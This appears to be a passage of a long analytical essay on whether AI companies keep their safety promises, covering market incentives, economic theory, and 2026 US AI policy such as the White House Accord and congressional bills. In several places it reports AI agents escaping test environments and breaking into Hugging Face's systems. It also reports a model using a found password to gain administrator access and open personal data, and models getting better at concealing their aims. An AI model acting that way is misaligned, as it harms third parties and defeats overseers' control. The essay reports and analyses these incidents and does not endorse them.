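Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon is hard to reconcile with its new safety policy, where it wrote that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". By that standard, the refusal achieved rather little, because OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. Anthropic might even have limited the harm by staying. It decided about weapons and surveillance by asking what it would itself take part in, in line with the strict duty view, but it decided about pausing by asking what would happen if it stopped and others didn't.

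The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic will accept heavy losses as long as it stays at the frontier. Refusing a customer costs money, but a long pause could make the company fall behind its competitors, and its whole strategy depends on keeping up with them.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

Promises about how a company treats its own staff are harder for outsiders to check. Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can raise concerns about possible violations, and the company promises to "track and appropriately investigate" them. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal warnings.

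Executives are tempted to ignore warnings because most are false alarms. Suppose staff raise twenty serious concerns in a year, each takes a week to investigate, and only one points to a real disaster. Executives who ignore them all will be right nineteen times and save months of work, but the disaster will do enough damage to outweigh the savings. Reporters who look back after an accident also tend to find the warning that came true, and the report doesn't show how many others OpenAI took seriously. Still, a company that works with systems this dangerous should expect to investigate many false alarms.

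OpenAI's framework calls for testing versions of a model that almost never refuse dangerous requests, so that testers can see what the model can do. Testing can therefore be one of the riskiest moments in a model's development, but the framework requires extra safeguards during development only for models classed as Critical.

OpenAI soon had to apply that rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company said another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company was also rewriting the framework, which it had expected to update before any model reached that level. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the first of its kind. OpenAI released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's protections as significantly strengthened.

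OpenAI applied the category when it could have argued that Astra fell just short, and it says it added safeguards. That counts in its favour. But the release came only about six weeks after the Hugging Face break-in became public, so the rating doesn't seem to have caused a long delay. OpenAI also judged for itself whether the new safeguards were good enough.

### Scores for the whole industry

Famous disputes are a biased sample, since companies that quietly keep a promise rarely make the news. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored sixteen companies on promises first made to the Biden administration in 2023. They used a detailed rubric and considered only what each company had publicly disclosed.

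The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. A company also has a commercial interest in protecting its weights, which are among its most valuable property. The low average is therefore better evidence of secrecy than of neglect. A high score can overstate how safely a company behaves. OpenAI ranked first for public evidence of keeping its promises, but its agents broke into another company's systems the following summer.

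The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which covers how companies behave as well as what they publish, still gave Anthropic its top grade in July 2026, after the company had dropped its most demanding promise. The grade compares many practices across companies, and most of Anthropic's rivals had promised less to begin with, so Anthropic could drop that promise and still rank first. A company can stay at the top of such a ranking even as every company in it becomes less strict.

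### What separates the promises that held

| Promise | Pressure | What the company did | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: level-three safeguards | A more capable model was ready | Kept it after trimming it | Up to a tenth of staff on security and related work |
| Anthropic: no dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Rivals, and safeguards it couldn't build alone | Made delay depend on rivals | A pause, possibly a long one |
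| OpenAI: help a safer rival | Growth and investors | Left it out of its new principles | Most of its business |
| Google: no AI for weapons | National rivalry and a growing defence market | Kept it for almost seven years, then dropped it | A chance at $10 billion, then a whole market |
| Anthropic: two banned military uses | Government threats | Kept it | Federal business and perhaps some contractors |

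The size of the sacrifice explains much of this. The companies kept promises that took staff time or lost them a customer, and loosened those that could have made them fall behind their competitors. Google's pledge fits this pattern less well, because turning down weapons work wouldn't have stopped it from building leading models. Five cases are also too few to establish a rule.

Who decides that a promise applies also seems to matter, because a company that decides for itself can avoid that conclusion without lying. The Pentagon asked Anthropic a direct question, and everyone could see the answer. To trigger a pause, however, Anthropic would have had to conclude from ambiguous evidence, and against its own interests, that its model was too dangerous. Similarly, to trigger the Charter promise, OpenAI would have to declare that a competitor was both trustworthy and ahead.

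A smaller OpenAI promise shows how outside oversight can help. As part of its restructuring, the company agreed with California's attorney general to add, within a year, a director to the nonprofit's board who didn't also sit on the company's board. It appointed the safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* complains that this was the bare minimum and looked like public relations after the July incident. That may be true, but OpenAI kept the promise, which had a deadline, a clear test and an official who could enforce it.

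Companies usually explain their revisions as lessons learned, and some clearly are. But learning should make demanding promises stricter about as often as looser. In these documents, companies mostly added reports, goals and reviews, while the promises they removed include a commitment to pause, strong security requirements and a ban on weapons. One would expect this pattern if competition influenced which lessons the companies acted on.

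Companies don't always act as their written policies suggest, though. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which nothing in its loosened policy clearly required. A company may therefore do either more or less than it promises in writing. The main advantage of a written promise is that outsiders can hold the company to it, but they can't if the company can rewrite it whenever it likes. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a justification when they make a material change to their frameworks. They can still make the change, and they can justify dropping a precaution by saying that their competitors don't take it.

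## Do customers, employees and investors reward safety?

A company that can rewrite its own promises has little reason to keep the expensive ones unless someone penalizes it for dropping them. A race to the top relies on customers, employees and investors to apply that pressure. Economists have long debated whether such pressure can keep an ethical company in business, and their arguments help show which evidence matters.

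### When competition drives out scruples

Shleifer's *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) argues that competition often causes conduct that people blame on greed. For example, children are cheaper to hire than adults, so a shoe factory that employs them can lower its prices. Its competitors then have to lower theirs, which reduces their owners' incomes. Shleifer assumes that people spend more on behaving ethically when they have more money, so these owners become less willing to pay extra for adult workers. Some hire children too, and some of those who refuse go out of business.

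A company with a famous brand can resist competitive pressure to act unethically for longer. Protesters may be able to shame Nike out of using child labour, because customers pay extra for its name, but a subcontractor with no spare profit would have to close if it stopped. Shleifer is hopeful only about the long run, in which competition makes societies richer and people in them demand better behaviour, but that could come too late to prevent irreversible harm.

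Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, reach a more surprising result. Under some conditions, the strength of competition makes no difference to how ethically companies behave. In their model, a company improves its conduct until

α × W′ = c′ + φ′

Here W′ is the harm per customer that slightly better conduct prevents, and α is how much the owner cares about that harm compared with profit. The extra cost per customer is c′, and φ′ is the discount that would keep customers who dislike the change. Nothing in the equation depends on how strong the competition is.

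Suppose a chatbot company is considering a filter against scams. The filter costs $1 a month per customer, and it blocks enough innocent requests that customers would want $2 off. It also prevents $8 of harm to other people, which the owner counts at half its value. The filter is therefore worth $4 to the owner and costs $3 including the discount, so the company adopts it and cuts its price by $2 to keep its customers.

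| Monthly profit per customer without the filter | Profit with the filter | Dewatripont and Tirole's owner, whose concern never changes | Shleifer's owner, who cares less as profits fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $7 | Adopts it | Adopts it |
| $4 | $1 | Adopts it | May drop it |
| $2 | −$1 | Can't afford it | Can't afford it |

When competition has cut profits to $2, a scrupulous company would lose money on every customer, while a company whose owner never wanted the filter would not. The most scrupulous companies are therefore the most exposed to this loss. Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that if customers prefer the less ethical product and competition is intense, every company adopts the standard of the least ethical profit-seeker, even if all the others are non-profits. They cite research finding that American non-profit hospitals put more weight on financial results when they faced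 more for-profit competition.

Dewatripont and Tirole's result also depends on companies being free to change their prices. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but only 50 million subscribers, according to 9to5Mac, and OpenAI can't lower the price for users who already pay nothing. When prices are fixed, as they effectively are for a free chatbot, Dewatripont and Tirole find that stronger competition lowers standards if customers dislike a precaution and raises them if customers want it.

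*The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that markets transmit moral values so imperfectly that companies behave less ethically than they should, even when some of them are very scrupulous.

None of this theory applies well to catastrophes. Dewatripont and Tirole assume that the harm and the cost of preventing it both grow with the number of customers, which is roughly true for a scam filter. But one dangerous model can do enormous damage with few users, or before it has any.

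### The week Claude reached number one

At the end of February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI signed its own deal, which gave customers an unusually clear choice. Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store that Saturday. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* that users were boycotting ChatGPT over the contract.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the app-data firm Sensor Tower that Claude's American downloads roughly doubled in two days and its revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 60%. Sensor Tower also estimated that the number of Americans deleting ChatGPT almost quadrupled in a day. ChatAI's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic’s Pentagon Clash Draws Attention* cites another firm's estimate that Claude had 11.3 million daily mobile users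 by 2 March, up from about 5 million a month earlier.

The dispute doesn't explain all of that. Claude ranked 131st on 30 January, according to Digiday, and entered the top ten on 13 February, after Anthropic ran Super Bowl adverts about OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Anthropic had also just released a feature that let users import their history from elsewhere. Downloads of Google's Gemini rose too, although Google had no part in the dispute, so some people may simply have been leaving ChatGPT.

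ChatGPT lost fewer users than the deletions suggest. Lee reports that its daily users in the US fell only 2% from the previous week, and that its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

If one in twenty of Claude's 6.3 million extra daily users paid $20 a month, Anthropic would gain roughly $76 million a year, which is less than half a day's revenue at its third-quarter rate. But even a small boycott could offset a contract worth up to $200 million, since OpenAI would lose that much if 1.7% of its subscribers cancelled a $20-a-month plan for a year.

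*Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and market may be more compatible than critics had assumed. That seems fair for surveillance and autonomous weapons, which ordinary people understand and many dislike. In the same week, however, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't make its models safe. Download figures can't separate the effects of two decisions made so close together, but any customers who left over the dropped promise were far outnumbered by new ones.

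### What buyers usually care about

Customers usually react to how well a product works for them. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, found that Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release with an unfavourable reception. One of the two main complaints was about a new weekly usage limit.

Customers sometimes want a product that is worse for them. Users helped get an over-flattering GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users wanted the old model back, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 as less likely to make things up, but users had become attached to GPT-4o's manner. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and in October he promised a version with more of the personality people had liked. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*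 (2026) describes the Keep4o campaign, whose supporters circulated petitions and discussed moving to other services.

Some customers who preferred the old AI model surely had good reasons, such as creative work that went better with it. But Dewatripont and Tirole's economic model covers customers who want something now that may harm them later, and a company competing for those customers has a reason to be less careful.

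Few people compare AI products closely enough to reward the safest one. According to *Dream machine* (2026), fewer than 10% of ChatGPT users visited a competitor for most of the year, and 9% of consumers paid for more than one of the leading AI services.

Businesses probably choose more carefully, since an unreliable model can cost them money or leak their data. InterCapital, an investment firm, says Anthropic's legal form and published safety research help Anthropic sell to regulated industries. It also reports that Claude handles 42% to 54% of corporate coding work, compared with about 21% for OpenAI. A bank might therefore choose Claude for the quality of its code and cite the safety research afterwards.

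Business customers can also cut their usage fairly quickly, while Anthropic must keep paying for computing power, as Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. This gives customers real influence over whether Anthropic fixes the faults they notice.

Customers don't seem to have rewarded safety much after the break-ins of summer 2026. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He attributes this to unpopular Claude models, problems over data retention and the quality of OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's models had also broken into other people's systems, so a worried customer couldn't avoid the problem by switching between the two companies. Still, model quality appears to have mattered more to buyers than the break-ins.

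A principled decision can even put off business customers. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

### Employees who accept less, and employees who own shares

Dewatripont and Tirole expect employees' scruples to survive competition better than owners' do. If people will work for less at a careful company, its costs fall, which helps it match its rivals' prices. Suppose staff at the chatbot company would accept $2 less pay per customer in return for the scam filter. The filter would then cost the company $1 per customer instead of $3, and the company could afford it even with a profit of $2 per customer. If staff would accept $3.50 less, even an owner who cared only about profit would adopt the filter.

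Some AI researchers give up money on principle, as Coxon did by resigning. But Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half between May and November 2026, so a researcher who joined that spring could make a lot of money. Anthropic's success at recruiting therefore doesn't show that its staff accept lower pay for the sake of safety.

When researchers change jobs for ethical reasons, they can also leave their old employer less careful. Suppose two developers each have 100 researchers, and 30 at each would object to an unsafe release. If 20 objectors leave the developer more likely to make such a release and join the other, the industry still has 60 objectors, but only 10 of them are among the 80 researchers left at the first developer, and 50 are among the 120 at the second.

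Staff have sometimes changed a company's decision. Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after employees protested in 2018. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within a week. The employees defeated a non-profit board whose job was to put the mission before profit, and many of them were about to have a chance to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion. But the board hadn't accused Altman of a particular safety failure, so the employees weren't opposing safety as such.

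Anthropic's employees also have some formal power, through a special class of shares that lets them vote on limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake who can elect most of the directors. But employees own ordinary shares too, which gives them a reason to oppose a slowdown. If Anthropic slowed down alone and its share price fell by a fifth as a result, roughly the loss in Gan's model, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $1 million.

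### What investors paid for

Investors who care about safety could help a careful company by accepting lower returns, or refuse to buy shares in one that seemed dangerous. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* that Anthropic was telling potential investors that AI could end humanity.

The version published in October warned that Anthropic's models had become better at concealing their aims, and that the company might become less able to measure how well they were aligned. It also disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. In one case, Mills writes, a model gained administrator access with a password it had found, changed settings and opened someone's personal information.

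Investors still bought Anthropic's shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, but had fallen to about $95 by mid-afternoon.

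On purely financial grounds, investors may have been right to ignore the risk of extinction. Someone who bought shares in a supermarket chain instead of Anthropic would lose everything too, so the risk is no reason to prefer the supermarket. Tan's rival countries ignore the size of a shared disaster for the same reason. Shareholders should care more about a smaller accident that ruins only Anthropic, but they evidently expected its growth to outweigh that risk.

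The high price doesn't show that investors were paying for safety either. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against humanity's. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, gave Anthropic's governance the widest range of possible scores. If investors did apply a discount, demand was strong enough to hide it.

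Anthropic has protected its managers from shareholders who might want them to hurry. According to Anthropic's filing, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and the trust can choose most of the board. But shareholders can still sell their shares, and a low share price would make it more expensive to raise money for computing power.

Shleifer describes how competition for investors' money can make companies less honest. During the technology bubble around 2000, companies that exaggerated their earnings could raise money more cheaply and buy other companies with overvalued shares, which pressured honest companies to exaggerate too. An AI developer that promises the fastest progress may have a similar advantage. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus, despite its warnings, plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If he's right, Anthropic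 didn't expect investors to pay more for caution.

OpenAI, by contrast, gave safety as a reason not to go public in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes Altman as saying the company had to deal with "what is going to be required for safety and alignment". Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reports that market conditions did not cause the delay. But Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, had reported in June that OpenAI was considering the same delay because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation.

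Both reasons may be true, though the commercial one became public more than two months earlier. Postponing a share sale doesn't by itself slow the development of any model, but it may help safety a little because OpenAI won't yet have public shareholders who expect growth every quarter.

### Courts and insurers

Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders, but only up to what the company owns. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, Anthropic's entire value in November would cover 150,000 deaths, and far fewer if the accident lowered its share price. Once damages exceeded the company's value, a larger disaster would cost it nothing extra, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

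Insurance could make the company pay earlier, because insurers charge before anything goes wrong and can charge careful companies less. In the hospital case, full cover against the 1% chance of disaster would cost at least $500 million, so developer A would rather wait than launch early for a gain of $200 million. But A can lose at most $5 billion in court, so it has no reason to buy more cover than that. That much cover would cost only about $50 million. The law would have to require at least $20 billion of cover for the premium alone to make A wait.

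Anthropic has warned that insurers may be unable to cover the largest losses, which are the ones premiums would most need to reflect. A government could cover those losses, but it would have to charge risky developers more than careful ones to preserve the incentive to be careful.

Shareholders are in a stronger legal position than outsiders. American law lets them sue a company that hides a serious risk when it sells them shares, which helps explain why Anthropic filled more than 90 pages with risk factors. The company could owe investors heavy damages for failing to mention a danger, even if it would never pay in full for the harm to everyone else.

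### Which dangers cost a company money

| Danger | Who can see it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery that spoils the product | Users, within days | OpenAI withdrew the update |
| An appealing manner that may harm some users | Few users, and many enjoy it | Customers got GPT-4o back |
| Surveillance and autonomous weapons | The public, after an open dispute | Claude gained users and ChatGPT lost some |
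| Models breaking into real systems | Victims, then the press | OpenAI still gained on Anthropic, whose shares sold above the planned range |
| A catastrophe that hasn't happened yet | Mostly specialists | Investors read the warnings and bought |

AI companies lose business over a danger when customers can see it, dislike it and have a better alternative. These conditions apply to much of everyday safety, and sometimes to a moral question that makes the news. They hardly apply to catastrophic risk, which customers can't observe and which falls mostly on other people.

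Rewards for visible safety can even draw effort away from safety work that customers don't see. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, and every ten who work on reliability bring in $50 million of extra sales, while research on keeping control of advanced AI brings in nothing. If the company followed only customer demand, it would put all 100 on reliability. It would have an excellent reputation for safety even though none of its researchers were working on the risk of losing control of advanced AI, which it describes as existential in its prospectus.

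## How governments weigh safety against national advantage

Customers pay very little for protection against disasters they have never seen, so governments mostly have to make developers provide it. In the hospital case, Developer A counted only $50 million of the $500 million in expected harm, because courts couldn't collect the rest. The government of the country where the patients live has reason to count all of it. If A and B are both American, an early launch moves $200 million of business from one to the other with no gain to the country. The U.S. government should therefore want both companies to wait, and Congress could pass a law that makes them.

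Now suppose B is Chinese. The $200 million becomes a national gain, and an American law binds only A. On these figures, Washington should still want A to wait, unless it thinks a month's lead over China is worth more than $300 million to national security. Officials who expect the winner to dominate the world would value that month far more. How a government describes the competition therefore affects how much risk it will accept.

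### Washington's race language

The second Trump administration began by describing AI as a race. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration. According to the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit helps explain the American refusal. Vance wanted less discussion of safety and more of opportunity, and he warned against "excessive regulation".

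Trump ordered officials to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. In its opening statement, Trump writes that achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative.

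The plan did tell federal agencies to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and it supported research into how models work. But talk of a race favours some kinds of safety over others. A company that cuts its testing short may seem patriotic, even though a model that could help terrorists build a weapon still counts as a security problem.

### Voluntary access and a forced withdrawal

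On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. On 2 June 2026, he signed an order that partly reversed that decision, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Developers may now give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Clark, in *Trump's AI Order Tests Big Tech's Appetite for Oversight*, notes that the order does not require a licence or approval.

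Even this was politically difficult. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that an earlier version "still couldn't survive a few last-minute calls" in May, although it also disclaimed any power to compel companies.

A new capability probably did more than moral argument to change minds. Amodei says Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose Anthropic model that turned out to be very good at finding software flaws, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". By early May, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) was describing a "fire-alarm moment" in Washington. The rest of the order fits this explanation, since it also set up a cybersecurity clearinghouse and gave federal agencies new instructions on defending their systems.

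The administration did not want to look like a regulator. The White House wrote on social media, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," and said that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. Haug Partners, a law firm, quotes the post and adds that the president may lack the power to compel access without a new law.

The administration didn't publish the detailed rules. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials wanted to review models when they were as close to launch-ready as possible, and that the reviewers would be a mix of officials rather than a single agency. A serious drawback of this timing is that the review comes too late to prevent incidents during internal testing, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model.

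Fortune's sources also said the framework left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That exemption helps smaller companies catch up, but it also covers the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. The administration can do little to include those models, because Chinese developers have no reason to volunteer for an American security review.

On 12 June, ten days after the government signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system.

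The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that access isn't voluntary when the administration punishes companies that refuse its requests. The think tank is "certain" that OpenAI noticed what had happened to Anthropic. This is a guess about what OpenAI's executives were thinking, but a sensible one, since they had seen the government turn on Anthropic over military contracts a few months earlier.

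Congress wrote the export-control laws mainly to keep technology from foreign adversaries. These laws let officials act within days and largely in private, which is useful in an emergency. But an order to one company doesn't bind its competitors. If the government stops A in the hospital case and leaves B alone, B launches, A loses $200 million of business, and the patients still face B's faulty model.

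Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a White House that opposes regulation but intervenes case by case, with few published standards. A company can't easily plan its safety work around standards it hasn't seen, and it may decide its money is better spent on staying on good terms with officials.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). Trump prefers the term, and he ordered federal agencies to use it that same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

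Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Amodei for Anthropic, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, in which each company promises "four layers of controls and audits".

| Layer | What each company promised | What it still decides for itself |
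|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' abilities and alignment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they don't hack other systems | How much risk is too much |
| Internal checks | To give a team the power to confirm that the controls work and that staff fix any faults | Who joins the team |
| Outside audit | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Which auditor to hire |
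| Board oversight | To have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and see that staff fix the faults | Which directors serve |

The Accord sets no penalties for breaking these promises and, as Gan points out, no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". When reporters asked about oversight, he said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Such oversight is difficult, but Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested frontier models for years.

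In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, objects mainly that each company can decide how broad and thorough its own oversight will be. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, saw the same feature as a success. Basu reports that he credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both men therefore see the companies as in charge under the Accord, but they disagree about whether to trust them.

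The record gives little reason for trust. Even OpenAI, which had the best public record on the 2023 promises to the Biden White House, later had the Hugging Face break-in. Still, the Accord asks for more than many companies had promised before. Outside audits were unusual enough in 2025 that G42, which isn't among the six signatories, stood out for promising them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Accord in many ways a positive step but says it leaves questions unanswered.

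One such question is who checks the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" here. Her worry is reasonable, although her company sells AI audits and stricter rules for auditors could bring it business. Suppose a strict auditor would find a fault in half of A's models and a lenient one in a tenth, and each fault delays A by a month and costs it $200 million. The strict auditor then costs A an average of $100 million per model and the lenient one $20 million, so A has a financial reason to choose the lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the ratings turned out to be far too generous.

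The Accord adds no fine, so it leaves the payoffs in the hospital case unchanged. It could help more in the assurance game, where A will wait if it is confident that B will wait too. An auditor could give A that confidence by telling it that B was still testing. But the auditors report to each company's own board, so A may never hear what B's auditor found. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and they could exchange audit results at those meetings if antitrust law allowed it.

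Incidents helped bring about the Accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the promise about hacking to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached systems outside their tests. Rivalry helps explain why the government asked for so little. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that on the day of the signing Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology and Vance argued for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Even Amodei, who called the Accord only "a start", told reporters that everyone needed to work together to "win safely".

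In early October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Putting the head of the intelligence agencies in charge suggests that the White House still thinks of AI mainly as a matter of national power.

The Accord is a clear example of substitution. It says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but Trump still opposes federal legislation.

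### What Congress might make compulsory

Rivalry with China can also build support for AI safety legislation. Newsweek reported in September that the rivalry was driving unusually broad agreement in Congress on AI legislation, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). After the June order, Senator Ted Cruz wrote that Congress must deal with catastrophic risk "without ceding ground to China", according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*. But agreeing on a specific rule has been harder. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus had proved "elusive", and that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of the House's AI task force.

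By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating AI. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compared them. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What sets it apart |
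|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Government evaluators work inside companies, developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

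Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would have to satisfy the government before releasing a model, which is close to the burden of proof that Häggström wants. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, so the regulator would have to spot the danger and act in time. This difference could decide the outcome in the hospital case, where the tests are unclear. A regulator with approval powers can withhold approval for another month to wait for better results, whereas one who has to show that the model is dangerous may lack the evidence to do so.

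The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during testing, so neither approach would necessarily have prevented them. The SAFE AI Act would do more to oversee testing by putting evaluators inside the companies. Its liability rule would make developers pay for more of the harm to outsiders, though still no more than the company is worth. The Act is also the only one of the three that includes a power to limit speed, the factor that matters most in Gan's model.

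The draft's weakness is its timing. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028. Gan assumes that racing developers take 18 months to get from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. If that is roughly right, the limits on speed could take effect after the period they were meant to slow.

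The Commerce Department is also a little awkward as a choice, because it exists to promote American business and would have to decide whether to hold back some of the country's most valuable companies. It also ordered Anthropic's models off the market in June, so companies might reasonably ask for clear limits on its powers. Unless Trump changes his mind, supporters of any bill would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

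### Do companies ask for rules from duty or for advantage?

AI companies have repeatedly asked for regulation in 2026. In early June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would turn recent and pending state laws into national rules (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Altman met congressional leaders the same week. Later that month, executives proposed to G7 leaders that companies and governments share some oversight through a common standards body.

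Sacks calls Amodei's plans for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the rules it wants at the public's expense. He argues that large companies can afford the fixed costs of complying and small ones can't, which is a real concern. But Amodei's June proposal would exempt most start-ups, because it applied only to models above a threshold of computing power. A new company that wanted to compete at the frontier wouldn't be exempt, though it would need billions of dollars for computing anyway, and testing would cost a small fraction of that.

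Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass government-approved tests before they carry passengers. He wanted mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill differs from Amodei's public proposal in ways that are relevant to the company's motives.

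| | Amodei's essay, June 2026 | Anthropic's leaked bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects | Evaluators who need no licence |
| When the government can block a model | When it finds unacceptable risk in light of an outside assessment | When it shows a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent |
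| State laws | Anthropic says it helped to pass laws in California, New York and Illinois | The bill would override some of them |

The leaked bill is weaker on every point compared. The Next Web reported that safety advocates also called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the leaked bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

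Sacks's charge doesn't match this bill well. A company that wanted to crush small rivals with paperwork would ask for expensive licences and a powerful regulator, and Anthropic's draft avoided both. Lansing's complaint that Anthropic prefers weak rules to strong ones matches the bill better. The same clause can't easily support both accusations, although a company could want strict rules for newcomers and weak ones for itself.

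There are also more innocent explanations. In his June essay, Amodei had asked for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and having to persuade a judge is one such safeguard. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models that same month, so by October the company had reason to want a judge involved. A lobbyist may also weaken a bill to help it pass, since a weak law does more good than none. But if that was the reason, Anthropic could have said so publicly instead of circulating the bill in confidence.

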